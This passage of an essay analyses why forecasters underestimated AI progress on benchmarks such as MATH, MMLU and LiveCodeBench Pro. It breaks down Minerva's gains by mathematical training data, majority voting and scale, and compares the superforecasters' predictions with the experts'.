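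The size of the MATH error partly depends on timing. Google published the 50.3% result on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted for that year's forecasts. If it had published a day later, the record would still have been 6.9%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But timing can't explain the errors in the longer-range forecasts. The same forecasters expected a score just above 50% in 2025, and Google almost reached it three years early. Steinhardt also commissioned a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, in which 50.3% was around the 75th percentile for 2026.

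Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express on some questions, but that doesn't explain the error either. In a reply to Steinhardt, the forecaster Eli Lifland estimated a 90% chance that, without the limit, the result would still have exceeded his 95th percentile.

Machine learning researchers probably wouldn't have predicted this better than the forecasters did. Steinhardt had been surprised that the forecasters expected more than 50% on MATH even by 2025, and he thinks he was more optimistic about progress than most researchers. When his group released MATH, at least one person called it pointless because the problems were far too hard for models at the time. This evidence is anecdotal, since hardly any researchers had recorded their predictions.

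### Where Minerva's gain came from

The model that scored 50.3% was Minerva, which Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) describe in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They took PaLM, an existing Google language model in three sizes, and trained it further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. They kept the formulas, which earlier web collections had often filtered out. Minerva answered each question by writing many solutions and submitting the most common final answer, a method called majority voting. The largest model wrote 64 solutions to each MATH problem, and the smaller ones wrote 256.

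The table shows the percentage of MATH problems that each version solved.

| | 8 billion parameters | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 1.5% | 4.4% | 8.8% |
| Minerva (PaLM with mathematical training) | 14.1% | 27.6% | 33.6% |
| Minerva with majority voting | 25.4% | 43.4% | 50.3% |

PaLM's largest version scored 8.8%, below the forecast of 12.7%, while the smallest Minerva beat the forecast even without voting. By the usual formula, training that small model took about 5 × 10²² FLOP, including PaLM's original training on 780 billion tokens. OpenAI had used about six times as much for GPT-3 in 2020. Beating the forecast therefore did not require more compute than GPT-3 had used, although more compute helped Google reach 50%.

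Without voting, the score rose by 32.1 points from the smallest PaLM to the largest Minerva. Averaging over the two orders in which mathematical data and model size could be added, as in a Shapley decomposition, attributes 18.7 of those points to data and 13.4 to size. Voting then added 16.7 points. Because the results don't include PaLM with voting, all three changes can't be averaged this way. The figure for size is probably too low, because the largest Minerva trained on only 26 billion tokens of the mathematical data, compared with 164 billion for the smallest.

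The effect of step-by-step prompting is harder to separate. Lewkowycz and colleagues gave the models four worked solutions as examples, so PaLM's scores seem to include any gain from prompting. Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, notes that step-by-step prompting gave PaLM about 40 extra points on GSM8K, a set of easier school mathematics problems, and about 5 to 25 on other tasks. Its effect on MATH may have been much smaller, since PaLM with this prompting scored only 1.9 points above the earlier record. However, GPT-2 set that record, and it was a far smaller model that had trained on MATH's practice problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prompting.

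The results do show how forecasters can underestimate combined improvements by estimating each one separately on a weak model and adding up the points. Majority voting roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer at every model size. If it had done the same for the largest PaLM, the score would have risen by about 7 points, from 8.8% to 16%. After the mathematical training, the same doubling added 16.7 points.

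Other improvements overlapped. Training the smallest PaLM on MATH's practice problems raised its score from 1.5% to as much as 5.6%. The same training didn't help the smallest Minerva, whose score fell from 14.1% to between 12.9% and 13.4%, apparently because it had already learned whatever it could from the practice problems through its earlier training on mathematical text.

Minerva's gains were also much larger than the small improvements in the incremental explanation. Google trained all three sizes of PaLM on the same text, so compute grew in proportion to size. Across the three models, a tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by about 1.0. At that rate, the largest PaLM would have needed about 41 times more compute to match the gain from mathematical data, and another 4.7 times more to match the gain from voting. Together, the two gains are equivalent to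 about 190 times more compute, or 29 separate gains of 1.2×. Extra compute helped less between the two larger models, and at that slower rate the total would be more than 900×.

These figures extrapolate far beyond the largest PaLM and apply only to this test. Majority voting also used 64 times more compute for each answer. Still, most of the improvement came from one large change to the data and one simple way to use extra compute when answering, so it's hard to see the jump as the sum of many tiny advances. Researchers had already developed majority voting and step-by-step prompting, so the forecasters mainly missed how well existing techniques would work together on a model trained on the right data.

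### A forecast built from separate improvements

In July 2022 Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023. For MATH, he listed ways to improve on Minerva and estimated how many percentage points each might add.

| Possible improvement | Estimated gain in points |
|---|---|
| A better way to choose among solutions than majority voting | 8, possibly up to 25 |
| More mathematical data | About 5 |
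| A better-trained version of PaLM | About 4 |
| Better step-by-step prompting | 3 to 5, possibly 10 |
| A larger model | About 2 |

The central figures total 22 to 24 points. Steinhardt predicted a gain of 21 points if a large company tried to improve the score, and gave a 12% chance of no significant progress. After considering past trends and other people's forecasts, he settled on a median forecast of 73%.

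The best eligible score on MATH was 69.6%, from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics. This was at the 41st percentile of his forecast. On MMLU, where his median was 82%, the result was at the 66th percentile. Both results were well within the uncertainty he had estimated. Hypermind's forecasters again set their MMLU range too low, but their MATH range contained the result.

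Steinhardt explains in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that his reasoning was less accurate than his final numbers. He had forgotten that larger models usually train on more text, and that a new model might use less mathematical data than Minerva. OpenAI's specialised training used 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical data, compared with Minerva's 26 billion. OpenAI also found a better way to choose among solutions, which added about 10 points, but it used training data that the contest's rules excluded.

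Steinhardt's forecasts suggest that people can anticipate incremental research reasonably well if they list the likely improvements and leave room for others, and that the earlier error was therefore avoidable. But two benchmarks are too few to show that this method is reliable, and Steinhardt had the advantage of knowing about Minerva.

### The forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants in 2022. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions, and others were superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting many kinds of events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, the organisers report the probability each group had given to the AI results that later occurred.

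| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading comprehension test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and superforecasters did worse on all four questions. A better language model tends to score higher in mathematics, general knowledge and reading at the same time, so four misses are weaker evidence than they would be on unrelated subjects.

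Part of the superforecasters' error came from not following recent results. The 95th percentile of their first-round forecast for MATH in 2024 was 55%, just above the 50.3% that Minerva reached in July 2022. They raised their forecasts in the second round. Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have done better in the first round simply because they heard about Minerva in time.

The same people were too optimistic about other technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. The low AI forecasts therefore didn't come from a general tendency to underestimate technology.

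### LiveCodeBench Pro

The Forecasting Research Institute also regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it asked them to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

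The institute concludes that the median expert substantially underestimated progress. The result counts under the survey's rules, so the official 2026 figure can't be lower than 33%, even if models do worse on later problems. But the result comes from one set of problems, from the third quarter of 2025, and the benchmark's problems change over time.

In a comment on the results, a reader adds that this set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. When the survey took place, each of the four leading models had solved one, and together they had solved three different problems, or 20%. GPT-5.2 therefore solved only two more than the earlier models had together.

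With only 15 problems, the score depends partly on luck. A model that could solve 14% of such problems on average would solve at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time, and the chance that at least one of several such models would do so is higher. The result is good evidence that the experts' forecast for 2026 was too low, but not of how far off it was. It is even weaker evidence about research, because we can't tell from the score how much of GPT-5.2's improvement came from new methods, more training or longer reasoning.

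### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Forecasters have also expected too much of AI, especially when they assumed that a sudden jump would continue. MATH scores rose by about 2.9 points a month between March 2021 and June 2022. At that rate, they would have reached 85.1% in June 2023, more than 15 points above the actual score. Steinhardt found that very fast improvement on other benchmarks was usually followed by slower improvement, so he assumed that progress would be 60% as fast. His median forecast was still slightly too high, and so was the median of 74% on the public forecasting site Metaculus.

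The slower progress on adversarial CIFAR-10 is another useful counterexample, because robustness matters for systems that people rely on. MATH and MMLU may have attracted attention partly because models improved on them so quickly. A record of mostly benchmarks that later became famous will exaggerate how often forecasters were too cautious.

Higher scores can also overstate how useful a model has become. Lewkowycz and colleagues read the middle-sized Minerva model's answers to 100 problems and estimated that about 8% of its correct final answers on MATH came from faulty reasoning, rising to 30% at the hardest level. They found little sign that Minerva had memorised the problems, and its accuracy did not clearly fall when they changed the wording or the numbers in 20 questions. The largest Minerva also scored 65% on Poland's national mathematics exam, above the 2021 national average of 57%.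 Most of the improvement on MATH was therefore real mathematical ability, but it came from training aimed at mathematics. The same training did less for other subjects, raising the largest model's score on the science and mathematics parts of MMLU only from 58.7% to 63.9% before voting.

Forecasters who expected low scores may therefore have been more accurate about AI's practical value than about the benchmarks. None of these contests included questions about practical value, so their results can't show whether forecasters underestimated it too.

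### Research or spending

The forecasting errors came from both research and spending, in proportions that varied by forecast. For Cotra's report and the 2022 forecast for MATH, research was the larger cause, if research includes better data. Cotra forecast spending fairly accurately but greatly underestimated algorithmic efficiency, and even a small version of Minerva beat the MATH forecast.

The MMLU results for 2022 are similar. Gopher, which DeepMind published in December 2021, raised the best score from 53.9% to 60.0%, already above the 57.1% forecast for June 2022. Chinchilla, which took the same compute to train, then raised it to 67.5%, so 7.5 of the 13.6 points came without more training compute. The other 6.1 points are harder to attribute, because Gopher used more compute than GPT-3, the previous record holder, and different training data.

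Spending mattered more the following year. GPT-4 set the MMLU record without training specifically for the test, and Steinhardt attributes most of its gain to scale. He had expected scale to be the main cause but probably underestimated its effect slightly. For the Olympiad and LiveCodeBench Pro, companies haven't published enough about their training to separate the effect of spending from that of research.

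Even where research was the main cause, its success often depended on earlier spending. Lewkowycz and colleagues could test the effect of further training on mathematical data in PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, because Google had already paid to train it. The extra training took only about 3% as much compute as PaLM's original training and raised the score from 8.8% to 33.6%.
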